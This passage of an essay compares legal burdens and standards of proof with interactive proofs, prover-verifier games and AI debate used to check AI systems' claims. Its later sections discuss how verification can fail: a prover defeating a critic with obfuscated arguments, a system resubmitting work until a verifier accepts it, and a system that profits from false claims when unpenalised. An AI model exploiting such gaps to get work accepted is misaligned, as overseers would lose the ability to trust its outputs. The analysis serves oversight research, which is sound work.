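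Developers could make such proofs easier by planning for them from the start. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that researchers have mostly used alignment safety cases to justify a system after building it, whereas safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life. A developer that waits until the end may have built a system whose safety nobody can establish, when a different design would have been easier to check.

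## How legal burdens and standards of proof work

In disputes over debts, injuries and crimes, courts have long had to decide who must prove what and how strong the proof must be. A similar choice now arises for AI systems, where either developers must prove that a system is safe or someone else must prove that it is dangerous.

### A civil claim and a criminal charge

Suppose a cyclist in the United States sues a van driver over a collision. She has to prove that he drove carelessly, that this caused the collision, and that the collision injured her. She also has the burden of production on all three points, which means she must offer some evidence for each. If she offers no evidence of careless driving, the judge ends the case before the driver has to present any evidence. If she testifies that he went through a red light, the case can continue, because at this stage the judge asks only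 whether a reasonable jury could believe her.

The driver could now stay silent and hope that the jury doubts her. More likely, he will testify that his light was green. He may add that she was riding at night without lamps, which in most states would reduce what he owes. He has the burdens of production and persuasion on that point.

If the jurors find the cyclist and the driver equally believable about the traffic light, the cyclist loses, because she had to persuade them. If a traffic camera shows that she was right about the light but the jurors cannot decide about the lamps, the driver loses on that point and pays in full.

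A criminal charge goes through the same stages, but the prosecution bears nearly all the burdens. In January 2024, a jury in Adams County, Colorado, tried Alexis Teran Sanchez, who had been in a car accident at 19. *Petitioner's Opening Brief* (Partridge, Kelly and colleagues, 2025), written by his lawyers on appeal, describes the trial from his side. To support a charge of driving under the influence, the prosecution called a police officer, who had noticed bloodshot eyes, fast speech and a slight smell of alcohol. The police had not offered a breath test, and Teran Sanchez had refused a blood test.

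The defence did not have to produce anything. During jury selection, the judge told the jurors that the defence lawyers could play Go Fish through the trial and the burden would never shift to them. The jury acquitted Teran Sanchez of driving under the influence, but convicted him of the lesser offence of driving while ability-impaired and of two offences connected with leaving the scene. He argues on appeal that the judge's instructions set the standard of proof too low.

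In an American civil case, the judge can decide for either side without the jury if the evidence allows only one reasonable verdict. In a criminal case, the judge can order an acquittal if the prosecution's evidence is too weak, but can never order a conviction, however strong the evidence.

### The main standards

American civil courts usually apply the preponderance of the evidence standard. Under a jury instruction reproduced in Northeastern University's *Preponderance of the WHAT* (2023), the party with the burden of proof must show that its claim is "more probably true than not true". English courts call the same standard the balance of probabilities.

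Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The US Supreme Court made this a constitutional requirement in *In re Winship* (1970), a case about a 12-year-old boy accused of stealing $112. New York let its family courts decide such cases on the preponderance of the evidence. Buisman (2024) recounts that the judge found the city had met this standard but had not proved guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The boy faced up to six years in a training school. The Supreme Court held that a child who could lose his liberty for a crime was entitled to the same standard of proof as an adult.

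Clear and convincing evidence is a standard between these two. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Supreme Court required at least this standard before a state could commit someone to a mental hospital indefinitely. The Court thought a preponderance too weak because the person could lose his liberty. But it did not require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, partly because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that a state might never meet that standard, even for people who badly needed treatment. The Court therefore considered both the harm an error would do and how hard the claim was to prove.

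Some legal decisions have no agreed standard of proof. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violence, cites work by the legal scholar Sandra Mayson showing that American law has not settled how probable a future crime must be to justify detaining someone before trial.

Civil-law systems, such as those of France and Germany, describe the standard as the judge's conviction. In French criminal cases the judge needs an *intime conviction*, a deep personal conviction of guilt. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (Pi, Parisi and Luppi, 2020) reports that comparative lawyers generally treat this as equivalent to proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and that the French justice ministry translates the term that way.

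The larger difference is in civil cases. The legal scholars Kevin Clermont and Emily Sherwin argued in 2002 that civil-law courts expect the judge to be convinced even in ordinary private disputes, where a common-law plaintiff only has to be more likely right than wrong. In 1970, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a woman's claim to be Anastasia, the youngest daughter of the last Russian tsar. It said the judge needs a degree of certainty that silences doubts without completely excluding them, and it upheld the finding that she had not proved her identity.

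### How sure a court should be

The legal scholar John Kaplan used decision theory in 1968 to work out how high a standard of proof should be. In a criminal trial, convicting an innocent person is a false acceptance, and acquitting a guilty one is a false rejection.

Let p be the probability that the claim is true, and let Cfa and Cfr be the costs of a false acceptance and a false rejection, compared with a correct verdict. If the court finds for the party with the burden, there is a probability of 1 − p that it makes an error costing Cfa. If the court finds against that party, there is a probability of p that it makes an error costing Cfr. Finding for the party with the burden therefore has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × Cfa is less than p × Cfr, which is the same as

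p > Cfa / (Cfa + Cfr).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which matches the preponderance standard. Justice Harlan explained in *Winship* that in a civil suit for money, a mistake in favour of one side is generally no worse than a mistake in favour of the other. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. A threshold of 0.99 would mean that a false conviction is 99 times as bad as a false acquittal.

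Under the formula, the standard of proof depends only on the ratio of the harm of a wrongful conviction to the harm of a wrongful acquittal. Both harms are greater for murder than for shoplifting, but their ratio can be the same, so a single criminal standard can be right for both crimes.

*Decision Theory and Standards of Proof* (1981) contrasts Kaplan's model with the objections of another legal scholar, Laurence Tribe, who argued in 1971 that a criminal trial should not put a number on acceptable doubt. With a threshold of 0.91, the state would be telling jurors to convict someone even if they believed there was a 9% chance he was innocent. Kaplan's supporters can answer that any standard short of certainty carries some risk of convicting an innocent person, whether or not anyone states the number.

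### Ten guilty persons

The ten-to-one ratio comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in the 1760s: "It is better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer". *Lifting the Veil of Mona Lisa* treats this as a principle about how the law distributes errors. We can read the ratio to mean either that one false conviction is as bad as ten false acquittals, or that courts should acquit ten guilty people for every innocent person they convict.

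These readings are easy to confuse, but a threshold based on the ratio of costs does not produce the same ratio of errors. The number of each error also depends on which cases come to trial and how strong the evidence is. Suppose jurors estimate probabilities perfectly and convict whenever the probability of guilt is above 0.91. Here are two possible sets of 1,000 trials:

| Probability of guilt in each trial | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted |
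|---|---|---|
| 95% in 900 trials, 20% in 100 trials | 45 | 20 |
| 95% in 100 trials, 80% in 900 trials | 5 | 720 |

In the first set, prosecutors mostly bring strong cases, and the court convicts more than two innocent people for each guilty person it acquits. In the second set, the court acquits 144 guilty people for each innocent person it convicts. The jurors apply the same standard in both sets and minimise the total harm from errors.

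Aiming for a ratio of errors can also make a court worse without protecting more innocent people. In the first set, the court could reach ten to one by acquitting another 430 guilty people, but it would still convict the same 45 innocent ones.

Judges have suggested many different ratios. Pi and colleagues collected examples from the federal courts and all fifty states.

### Who should bear the burden

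The formula determines how sure a court should be, but not which side should have to produce the evidence. In 1997, the legal economists Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier proposed that courts could assign this burden in a way that keeps the cost of evidence low.

Suppose 100 customers each claim that a company sold them a faulty heater, and 20 of the claims are true. Either side can prove the truth in any case for $1,000. If the customers have the burden of proof, only the 20 with true claims will pay for evidence, because the others know the evidence would defeat them. The total cost is $20,000. If the company has the burden, it will pay for evidence in the 80 cases it can win, for a total of $80,000. The verdicts are the same either way, so the burden should be on the customers because that costs less.

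Now suppose that the company keeps test records for every heater and can prove its case for $100. Putting the burden on the company then costs only $8,000, so the company should bear it. In this model, the right choice depends on how often the claims are true as well as on whose evidence is cheaper. The argument works only if each side can afford its evidence and finds it worth buying. A customer will not spend $1,000 to prove that a $300 heater is faulty, so true claims will fail if customers have the burden.

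Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar and economist, argues that burdens of proof should be judged by how they affect people's behavior outside court as well as by what happens in court (Kaplow 2012). If courts hold people liable on weak evidence, they deter a larger number of harmful acts, but people may also avoid harmless or useful acts for fear of being wrongly held liable. A surgeon, for example, might refuse a risky operation that would probably help the patient. On this view, a good standard balances the harm it prevents against the useful activity it discourages, and it need not be the standard that leads to the fewest mistaken verdicts.

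A fixed probability threshold can even undermine its own success. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 factories illegally dump waste, and inspectors find contaminated water near 60% of those that dump and 6% of those that don't. That is 120 guilty factories and 48 innocent ones, so a factory with contaminated water nearby has a 71% probability of being guilty. A court that applies the preponderance standard would hold it liable.

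If the threat of liability then reduces the number of factories that dump waste to 50, inspectors find contaminated water near 30 guilty factories and 57 innocent ones. The probability that a factory near contaminated water is guilty is now only 34%. A court that considers how rare dumping has become would stop holding factories liable on this evidence, which would give them less reason not to dump. A court that wants to deter dumping might keep accepting the evidence, even though most of the factories it held liable would be innocent. Minimising mistaken verdicts and preventing harm therefore require different rules here.

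This disagreement may help explain why common-law and civil-law courts differ in their standards of proof. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* argues that the common-law standard in civil cases does not minimise expected error, given common-law rules of evidence, but may give people the strongest incentives to behave well. The higher and less precise civil-law standard could be a compromise between providing incentives and avoiding mistaken verdicts. This argument from an economic model shows that each standard could be reasonable, but not why each legal system adopted it.

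### Is a standard of proof a probability?

Many legal scholars doubt that a standard of proof is a probability threshold. One reason is a puzzle that the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published in 1977. Of 1,000 spectators at a rodeo, only 499 paid. The organiser has no other evidence and sues one spectator for the price of a ticket. The probability that this spectator got in without paying is 50.1%, which is above the threshold. The same argument would work against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid. *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) makes a similar point about criminal cases. If a high rate of offending among self-employed businessmen were enough for a conviction, courts could convict every one of them immediately.

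Claims with several parts raise another puzzle. Suppose the cyclist's evidence gives a 60% probability that the driver was careless and a 60% probability that the collision caused her injury. Each part is more likely than not, but if the two are independent, the probability that both are true is only 36%. Judges commonly tell juries to consider each part separately, which would let her win even though her claim as a whole is probably false.

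The evidence law scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argue that judges and jurors compare explanations instead of calculating probabilities. In a civil case, they find for the side whose explanation of the evidence is more plausible. In a criminal case, they convict if there is a plausible explanation on which the defendant is guilty and none on which he is innocent. On their view, the rodeo organiser loses because he has no account of what this particular spectator did. The jury also doesn't have to split the cyclist's claim into parts, because it compares her whole story with the driver's.

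This is probably a better description of how jurors think. But jurors still need a threshold, because they must decide how plausible an innocent explanation has to be before they acquit. They will convict almost nobody if they accept even a faintly plausible explanation, and many innocent people if they require a very plausible one. The choice of threshold depends on how bad it is to convict an innocent person compared with acquitting a guilty one, as in Kaplan's formula.

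Probability theorists can also use comparisons. Edward Cheng, another evidence scholar, proposed in 2013 that a civil jury should ask whether the plaintiff's story is more probable than the defendant's, not whether it is more than 50% probable. This handles the cyclist's problem in much the same way. The rodeo case may need a separate rule about how complete the evidence must be. The organiser could have issued tickets or called a witness. If a court refuses to decide the case on the crowd figures alone, organisers have a reason to provide such evidence next time.

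### When the other side has the evidence

Sometimes the party with the burden of proof cannot get the evidence because the other side controls it. In a case heard by an English court in 1863, a man named Byrne had been walking past a flour dealer's premises in Liverpool when a barrel fell on him from an upper window. Byrne could not say what had gone wrong inside, but the dealer was in a position to explain it. The trial judge dismissed the claim for lack of evidence of negligence. The higher court found in Byrne's favour because barrels do not usually fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless.

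Lawyers call this rule *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". It generally applies when the accident is a kind that rarely happens without negligence and the defendant controlled whatever caused it. In most American states, the rule satisfies the plaintiff's burden of production by letting the jury infer negligence from the accident, but the plaintiff must still persuade the jury. A defendant who offers no explanation may therefore win, though staying silent is risky.

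The US rule on process patents goes further. Suppose a company has patented a way of making a drug, and a competitor imports the same drug from a factory abroad. The patent covers only the process, and the company cannot enter the factory to check which one it uses. Under section 295 of the US patent statute, the company must show a substantial likelihood that the factory used the patented process, and that it made a reasonable effort to find out but failed. The court then presumes that the factory used the patented process. The competitor has the burden of proving otherwise, so it will usually lose if it keeps the factory's process secret.

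Under both rules, the claimant has to show something before the other side must answer, so a company doesn't have to open its records to anyone who accuses it. But the claimant may need those records even for this first step.

In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) found this problem in lawsuits about AI and older automated systems. They call it a "Catch-22" because claimants cannot justify access to a system without evidence about how it works, and cannot get that evidence without access.

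Cen and colleagues' most systematic evidence concerns TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples. They identified 24 cases in which the parties disputed access to its source code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21. These were criminal cases, so the prosecution had to prove guilt, but in practice the defendants had to justify inspecting the software used against them. In one case, a California court reasoned that published articles and patents already explained the method.

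A New Jersey court reached the opposite conclusion in 2021. It noted that the developer or law enforcement agencies had conducted 35 of the 36 validation studies. It also considered a similar program, FST. After another court ordered the disclosure of FST's code, reviewers found that the program left out some of the DNA data in a way that could overstate the likelihood of guilt. No validation study had revealed this problem. TrueAllele's developer had offered to let the defence inspect its code only under video surveillance, with handwritten notes and an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach. The court found that these terms made a meaningful review impossible.

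In Michigan, an automated system called MiDAS put the burden on people accused of unemployment benefit fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, it made fraud determinations without any human involvement. People who did not answer its questions within ten days automatically received a fraud determination. The state's auditor later reviewed more than 22,000 determinations and found that 93% did not involve actual fraud. Even someone who knew that her own determination was wrong could not have shown from her file alone that the system was unreliable.

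A court can also stop a party from relying on evidence that the party keeps secret. In Houston, a school district used scores from a secret formula to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The judge reasoned that the district should give up the policy if nobody could check the scores, but did not order the formula's owner to publish it. The district later agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that the teachers could not verify.

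Cen and colleagues propose a test for disputes over access. A court would first ask whether the claimant cannot prove her case now but could if she had the developer's access. It would then compare the benefits and risks of the access she requests with those of the minimum she needs to reproduce the alleged harm. Finally, the developer could offer an equally useful alternative, or keep its secrets and let the court draw an unfavourable conclusion. Comparing the benefits and risks would be hard because the court would have to estimate the value of evidence it had not yet seen.

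Some scholars would shift the burden of persuasion itself. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose this in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* for AI models trained on the output of earlier models. If a court has ruled that a model's training infringed copyright, courts would presume that models principally derived from it are tainted too. The later developers could escape liability by proving that their training data came from independent, lawful sources. As in the patent rule, the burden would fall on the party that has the records.

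Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues against special rules for new technologies, because they tend to protect established companies and become outdated. Dickinson would rely on general common-law principles instead. One of these, *res ipsa loquitur*, lets courts infer carelessness from an accident that rarely happens without it, such as a barrel falling from a window. It may not help much with AI systems, because few people could say how often a carefully built AI model makes a particular mistake.

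Cen and colleagues' wider review shows that a favourable burden of proof may do little to help someone who can't get the evidence to contest the other side's case. They began with prominent cases they already knew, so the review doesn't establish what share of AI claims fail for lack of evidence.

### Does the wording change verdicts?

All of these rules assume that jurors apply the standard they receive. In 1985, the psychologists Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton tested this with mock jurors in civil cases. They gave each person one of the three main standards, either in legal language or as a probability of 51%, 71% or 91%. Fewer people found for the plaintiff as the standard became stricter when it was given as a probability, but not when it was given in legal language. Kagehiro's later review, *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, reports the same contrast across several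 studies and finds that combining the numbers with the legal language also works.

American courts have mostly refused to express standards of proof as numbers. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) describes a Nevada trial in which the judge put the civil standard at just over five on a scale of ten, and reasonable doubt at about seven and a half. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1983, holding that reasonable doubt is "inherently qualitative". By Kaplan's formula, a threshold of 0.75 would mean that convicting an innocent person is only three times as bad as acquitting a guilty one.

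Many judges leave reasonable doubt undefined because they think its meaning is obvious. White and Cicchini (2019), in *Is Reasonable Doubt Self-Defining?*, tested this assumption by giving each mock juror one of the three standards. Conviction rates did not differ significantly between an undefined reasonable-doubt standard and either of the lower standards, according to Cicchini's blog, The Legal Watchdog (2018). The standards may still differ in effect, since a study can miss a small difference. Some other mock trials have found more convictions under the preponderance standard than under reasonable doubt.

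Extra wording can also weaken a standard. In an experiment with 300 mock jurors, Cicchini (2016) and his co-author Lawrence White found that 16% of those given a proper instruction on reasonable doubt convicted, compared with 29% of those also told "not to search for doubt" but "to search for the truth". *Testing the Impact of Criminal Jury Instructions on Verdicts* reports a similar effect in a second experiment. A juror who looks for the truth may choose the more likely story, which is the civil standard.

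The most recent large experiment concerns the instruction in Teran Sanchez's trial. The judge told the jury that the prosecution had failed to prove a charge if there was "a real possibility that the Defendant is not guilty". Lloyd and Langeberg (2025), in *The effect of jury instructions on verdict thresholds and guilt perception*, gave 896 people in the United States the same mock case with one of five instructions. Courts had upheld some of these instructions and struck down others.

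The Colorado instruction led to the highest share of guilty verdicts, but Lloyd and Langeberg describe this difference only as a pattern in their sample. However, people who read the sentence about a "real possibility" were significantly more confident of guilt than people who read the same instruction without it. When asked what the sentence meant, more than a third thought it gave the defence some burden of proof.

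Partridge and colleagues rely on this study to argue that the instruction is unconstitutional. The study gives stronger support to their claim that many people misunderstand the sentence than to their claim that it leads to more convictions. Mock jurors also know that nobody will go to jail, and real jurors discuss the instructions with each other. The Colorado Court of Appeals upheld the wording in two cases, with a dissent in each. In September 2025, the Colorado Supreme Court agreed to hear Teran Sanchez's appeal.

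English judges tell jurors to convict only if they are sure of guilt. In *Are you sure?*, McKeown, Keane and Stares report a survey suggesting that jurors may take "sure" to mean "absolutely certain". Jurors who required certainty would acquit many people the law intends them to convict. Zander notes in *Reasonable doubt?* that the direction has hardly changed in nearly 80 years, and recommends that an expert committee consider how to help jurors understand it.

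People disagree about what the criminal standard requires even when its wording stays the same. Dhami and her co-authors review studies in which some judges and mock jurors equated proof beyond reasonable doubt with a 90% or higher probability of guilt, while others set the threshold much lower. A defendant's chance of acquittal may therefore depend partly on who is on the jury.

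## Where the legal comparison holds and where it fails

An interactive proof leaves less to the judgment of the person deciding than a jury instruction does, because its designer states the permitted error rates as numbers. Proofs and trials otherwise have much in common.

### What they share

A single prover resembles a prosecutor whose opponent stays silent. The verifier rejects if the prover sends nothing useful, just as a court acquits if the prosecutor offers no evidence. The party with the burden has to build the whole case, and *Trust but Verify* says this makes checking feasible because the verifier only has to confirm individual steps. Both procedures must also end in a decision. Linna and Linna point out that a judge must deliver a judgment and may not answer *non liquet* ("it is not clear").

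In both trials and prover-verifier games, the rule for judging evidence is set before the evidence is presented. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) describes the view that standards of proof keep trials fair partly because everyone involved knows them in advance. In Anil and colleagues' games, a verifier that already knew the right answer could pick whichever rule produced it. A court that chose its standard after hearing the evidence could similarly justify any verdict.

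The comparison is closest in criminal trials, where the state has police, laboratories and money, and has to prove its case against someone with far less. But many civil cases put the burden on the weaker side, as when a worker sues a large employer. An interactive proof puts the burden on the stronger party because only that party can produce the proof.

Courts and verifiers draw different conclusions when a proof fails. Lord Hoffmann explained the English rule in *In re B (Children)* (2008), a case about the care of children: "There is no room for a finding that it might have happened." If the party with the burden fails to prove an event, the court treats it as not having happened and can't use the allegation as a reason to fear similar harm in future. A verifier that rejects the claim "this code is safe" has established nothing about the code, so an overseer can still be suspicious of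 it.

### What the 5% measures

Soundness limits how often a verifier accepts a claim if the claim is false, whereas a legal standard of proof concerns how likely a claim is to be true, given the evidence. In *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, Kaplow (2013) treats this difference as central to understanding legal decisions.

Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of false claims and 90% of true ones. If 100 out of 1,000 claims are true, it accepts 90 true claims and 45 false ones, so an accepted claim has a 67% chance of being true. If 900 are true, it accepts 810 true claims and 5 false ones, and the chance rises to 99%.

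| Share of all claims that are true | Share of accepted claims that are true | Share of rejected claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 67% | 1% |
| 50% | 95% | 10% |
| 90% | 99% | 49% |

A 5% false acceptance rate means that an accepted claim is 95% likely to be true only in the third row. In the last row, where most claims are true, nearly half of the rejected ones are true as well, so treating an unproved claim as false would often be wrong.

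Kaplow measures the strength of evidence by its likelihood ratio, or how many times more often the evidence appears when a claim is true than when it is false. Here the evidence is the verifier's acceptance, and the ratio is 90 to 5, or 18. Multiplying the initial odds that a claim is true by this ratio gives the odds after acceptance. If 10% of claims are true, the odds start at 1 to 9, and acceptance raises them to 18 to 9, or 2 to 1.

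We can use the ratio to work out when a verifier's acceptance would satisfy a court. For an accepted claim to be more likely true than not, more than about 5% of all claims have to be true. If proof beyond reasonable doubt means a probability of 90%, more than a third have to be true, and if it means 95%, just over half. Whether the same verifier's acceptance meets a legal standard therefore depends on the share of claims that are true in that setting.

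This matters much less when the soundness error is tiny, as in the protocols of Shu and colleagues, where it is about one in eight million. At that error rate, even if only one claim in 10,000 were true, an accepted claim would be more than 99.8% likely to be true, provided that honest provers submitted the true claims.

No court can state a limit like that for its jurors, and the same difficulty arises with human reviewers of AI systems. Zhang and colleagues prove that their review procedure can count as an interactive proof, but they model the verifier as an algorithm and say that an actual person would need separate treatment. They also require the guaranteed acceptance rate for true claims to exceed the maximum acceptance rate for false ones by a clear margin. Their review of the schedule with 100 requirements fails this test when the person checks correctly only 90% of the time, because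 it almost never accepts a true claim.

In one respect, soundness fits our sense of justice better than a bare probability. The rodeo organiser's crowd figures count as much against spectators who paid as against those who didn't, so a court that accepted the figures as proof would find against every paying spectator he sued, a false acceptance rate of 100%. People who think the organiser should lose may want something like soundness.

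### A defence based on incentives

Kaplow's work also provides the best defence of the comparison. He separates legal decisions about future conduct from those meant to influence what people do beforehand. An authority licensing a nuclear power plant is deciding about future conduct, so it needs to know how likely the plant is to be dangerous, which depends partly on how common dangerous plants are. Holding someone liable for dumping waste is meant to discourage others from doing it. For this purpose, Kaplow finds that the best rule depends on how often harmful and harmless acts lead to evidence strong enough for liability, and on the costs and benefits of discouraging each kind of act, rather than on how common the harmful act is.

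Soundness and completeness limit rates of this kind. Suppose an AI system in training earns 1 point for each accepted claim and loses 0.2 for each rejected one. With the error rates above, a true claim earns 0.88 points on average (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.2), and a false claim loses 0.14. The system does best by submitting only true claims, no matter how many false ones it could make. If it learns to do this, nearly everything the verifier accepts will be true. Without the penalty, a false claim would earn 0.05 points on average, and the system would do best by submitting everything.

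This defence concerns how burdens of proof ought to work. Kaplow himself says that conventional legal standards do depend on how common true claims are. *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof* criticises his proposal and argues that courts compare the plausibility of the two sides' accounts, and that this method is better because it suits the way people naturally reason.

The defence also applies better to training than to deployment. A hospital deciding whether to use an insulin pump's software is in the same position as the authority that licenses power plants. The hospital needs to know how likely this software is to be faulty and how much harm a fault would do. Kaplow notes that even a small probability of disaster can justify refusing a licence.

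### Being right without evidence

In the graph protocol, the prover has both graphs and can compute every answer it needs to give. Litigants, however, are often right about something they cannot prove. Cen and colleagues discuss *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider risk scores from COMPAS, a program whose workings are secret, when sentencing defendants. Loomis could check the information about himself that went into the program and see his score, but not how the program calculated it. The court required a written warning that nobody had validated the program on Wisconsin's population. If it was unreliable for people like Loomis, he had little chance of proving it.

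Evidence can also disappear. A developer may update or retire an AI model before anyone has examined the version that did the harm.

When evidence is missing, a court can consider who was likely to have it. *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) models an arbitrator who sets compensation using only what the two sides choose to submit. A party that submits nothing may be hiding something or may not know, and the arbitrator cannot check which. Shin works out how the arbitrator's rule should change with the quality of each side's information. A verifier in an interactive proof doesn't have to estimate what the prover knows, so it avoids errors from a wrong estimate, but it also has no way to help a prover that is right and has no proof.

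Courts also usually lack the verifier's best tool, random checks. A lawyer can surprise a witness, but the witness can prepare for the obvious questions, and nobody knows the probability that a lie will come out. Random checks work when there is a long list of facts to compare with reliable originals, such as a company's invoices, but they don't help establish a single event, such as whether a traffic light was red.

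### Zero-knowledge proofs in court

Showing evidence can harm the party that holds it. A company whose trade secret has leaked to a competitor may decide not to sue because it might have to describe the secret in court, where it could leak further. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) suggests using zero-knowledge proofs, which are interactive proofs that convince the verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, who helped found the theory of interactive proofs in 1985, co-wrote the paper.

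They illustrate the idea with a mathematician whose friend boasts that he can count the needles on a pine tree at a glance. She pulls off a handful without letting him see how many she took, and asks him for the number. If he can really count the needles on the tree, he only has to subtract the new total from the old one. If he can't, and the handful is equally likely to contain any number from 1 to 100, he has a 1% chance of guessing right. She learns nothing about the tree, because she can count the needles in her hand herself.

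Suppose a company accuses a competitor of stealing its customer list. Each side first makes a digital commitment to its own list, which prevents the other side from reading the list and the owner from changing it later. The two sides then jointly prove how many customers appear on both lists, without showing each other the lists.

The proof is sound only for the lists in the boxes, so the result means nothing if the competitor commits to a fake list. Bamberger and colleagues would leave this problem to auditors, contracts or court orders, with punishment for anyone who disobeys. The court would still have to decide whether the overlap amounts to theft. The method also needs an exact claim about digital data, so it could establish that two lists share 400 names but not that a driver was careless.

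The same approach might help in criminal cases where investigators want to keep their software secret but the defendant has a right to challenge the evidence it produced. *Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights* (Bitan, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) presents a working prototype for such cases.

In the case of FST, the DNA program whose code a court ordered disclosed, a defence expert argued that the function that discarded data must have been added after regulators approved the program. If the regulators had specified which changes needed new approval, a zero-knowledge proof could have exposed an unapproved version. But if the approved version had already contained the function, the proof would have succeeded, and the defence might never have seen the code. Bamberger and colleagues acknowledge that limited disclosure can prevent unexpected discoveries.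 They also think there was no good reason to keep FST secret.

In an abstract for a talk at Aarhus University, Canetti says that the law now balances harms because honouring everyone's rights seems impossible, whereas these techniques can honour them all. That seems too optimistic, because a defendant may want to search for faults that nobody has thought of, and such a search is hard to express in advance as an exact claim.

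Bamberger and colleagues think the party with the secret should naturally produce the proof, much as process patents put the burden on whoever has the information. They would require the same of a contractor that supplies a government agency with code too complex for the agency to understand. But a company has no reason to cooperate if its secret would lose it the case, and completeness doesn't help a claimant if her opponent holds the proof. A court would have to order the company to produce the proof or hold its silence against it.

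### Debate and the exchange of evidence

A single prover carries the burden throughout, whereas at a trial the need to answer passes back and forth, even though the burden of persuasion usually stays where it began. *Spotting a Preponderance* (Callen, 2018) quotes Ronald Allen's description of a plaintiff's evidence as "sufficient, until the defense produces some to the contrary, and so on". Debate between two AI systems is similar because the critic has to answer the prover's argument before the judge checks any of it. When the debaters defend opposite answers, the judge compares two cases, much as Cheng (2013) thinks civil juries should.

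Silence, however, has a different effect at trial than in debate. A defendant who calls no witnesses can still win if the jurors don't believe the plaintiff. Under the default that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose for debate after training, a critic that stays silent loses. The closest legal equivalent is a default judgment, which a court can give against a defendant who never responds to the claim.

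A single error also matters much more in the simplest debate protocol than in court. The cyclist can be wrong about the weather on the day of the collision and still win her case, but a prover that gets one step wrong can lose the whole debate. This rule suits a computation in which every step matters, but it would be harsh on a witness.

A defendant usually has her own interests to protect and her own account of what happened, while a critic may have neither. A critic that argues within the prover's framing of the problem adds less than a defendant does. Elasky and colleagues reviewed debates in which the critic had endorsed a wrong answer. In 85% to 100% of them, depending on the models, the critic had adopted the prover's framing instead of returning to the original question. Judges made a similar mistake with programs. For 35% to 70% of the wrong programs they accepted, they had run only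 the test cases that the debaters supplied.

The errors permitted in debate are closer to the civil standard of proof than to the criminal one. The main protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues must accept true claims at least 60% of the time and false ones at most 40% of the time. At those limits the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, so accepting a claim after one debate would raise its probability from 50% to 60%, which would satisfy a civil court but not a criminal one. AI developers can run hundreds of debates and take the majority verdict, while a court normally holds one trial.

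### Arguments too complicated to refute

A prover can defeat a critic with an obfuscated argument, one so complicated that nobody can find the flaw. We might then want the judge to make the prover show that there is no flaw, because the prover chose how to write the argument and could perhaps have written one that was easier to check. Courts ask the other side to explain itself for a different reason, which is that it controls the evidence, as the flour dealer controlled his warehouse. That reason doesn't quite fit here, because the prover may not know where the flaw is either.

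But suspicion alone should not shift the burden, because a critic can raise it about any long argument. A judge could require the critic to show something first, as the rules on falling barrels and process patents require of a claimant. In the factoring example, the fast test that shows the number isn't prime would be enough. In other cases, the critic might show that a few small errors would overturn the conclusion.

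Either showing seems a fair reason to put the burden of proof back on the prover. But an honest prover whose only argument is fragile would then lose, like a litigant whose only witness has died.

### Trying the same case again

Repeating an interactive proof makes it more reliable, but American law generally forbids the state to try someone again after an acquittal. The Supreme Court explained why in *Green v. United States* (1957). A jury that could have convicted Green of first-degree murder convicted him of second-degree murder instead. He won an appeal, and the government tried him for first-degree murder again. The Court ruled that the government could not do this, partly because a state "with all its resources and power" would be more likely to convict an innocent person if it could keep trying.

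Repeating a trial or a proof can make errors less or more likely, depending on who decides when to stop. Suppose each trial of an innocent person has an independent 5% chance of ending in conviction. If the state can hold up to three trials and stop as soon as it wins, it will convict 14% of the innocent people it tries. If it has to hold all three and accept the majority verdict, it will convict fewer than 1%. Repeated proofs use majority vote or a stricter rule. An AI system that resubmits its work until the verifier accepts it is like the state that can stop as soon as it wins.

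A prosecutor might get around the ban by changing the charge. In *Ashe v. Swenson* (1970), masked men had robbed six poker players. A jury acquitted Ashe of robbing one of them, and Missouri then convicted him of robbing another. The Supreme Court held that the state could not reopen the question of whether he had been one of the robbers. *Constitutional Law–Double Jeopardy–Collateral Estoppel Is Constitutionally Required in Criminal Cases*, a comment on the decision, again stresses how much more the state can spend than the average defendant. If an overseer counts a slightly edited program as a new claim, a prover can get around the limit in the same way.

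In civil cases, *res judicata* generally stops a losing plaintiff from suing again over the same claim. This lets people get on with their lives, but some true claims fail for good. An overseer has less reason to be so strict. If an AI system submits a better proof after a rejection, the overseer can consider it, as long as the limit on false acceptance covers all attempts combined.

In criminal law, an acquittal is final when the prosecution fails to meet its burden of proof, but a convicted defendant can appeal. Reviews of AI systems' work often reverse this by allowing another attempt after a rejection and ending the checking after an acceptance. A false acceptance is therefore the error least likely to be discovered.

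### What legal burdens are for

The Court in *Green* also wanted to spare defendants the expense, ordeal and anxiety of repeated trials. These are harms even if every verdict is correct. An overseer who rejects good code three times does not put anyone on trial, though the rejections waste work and may deprive people of something useful.

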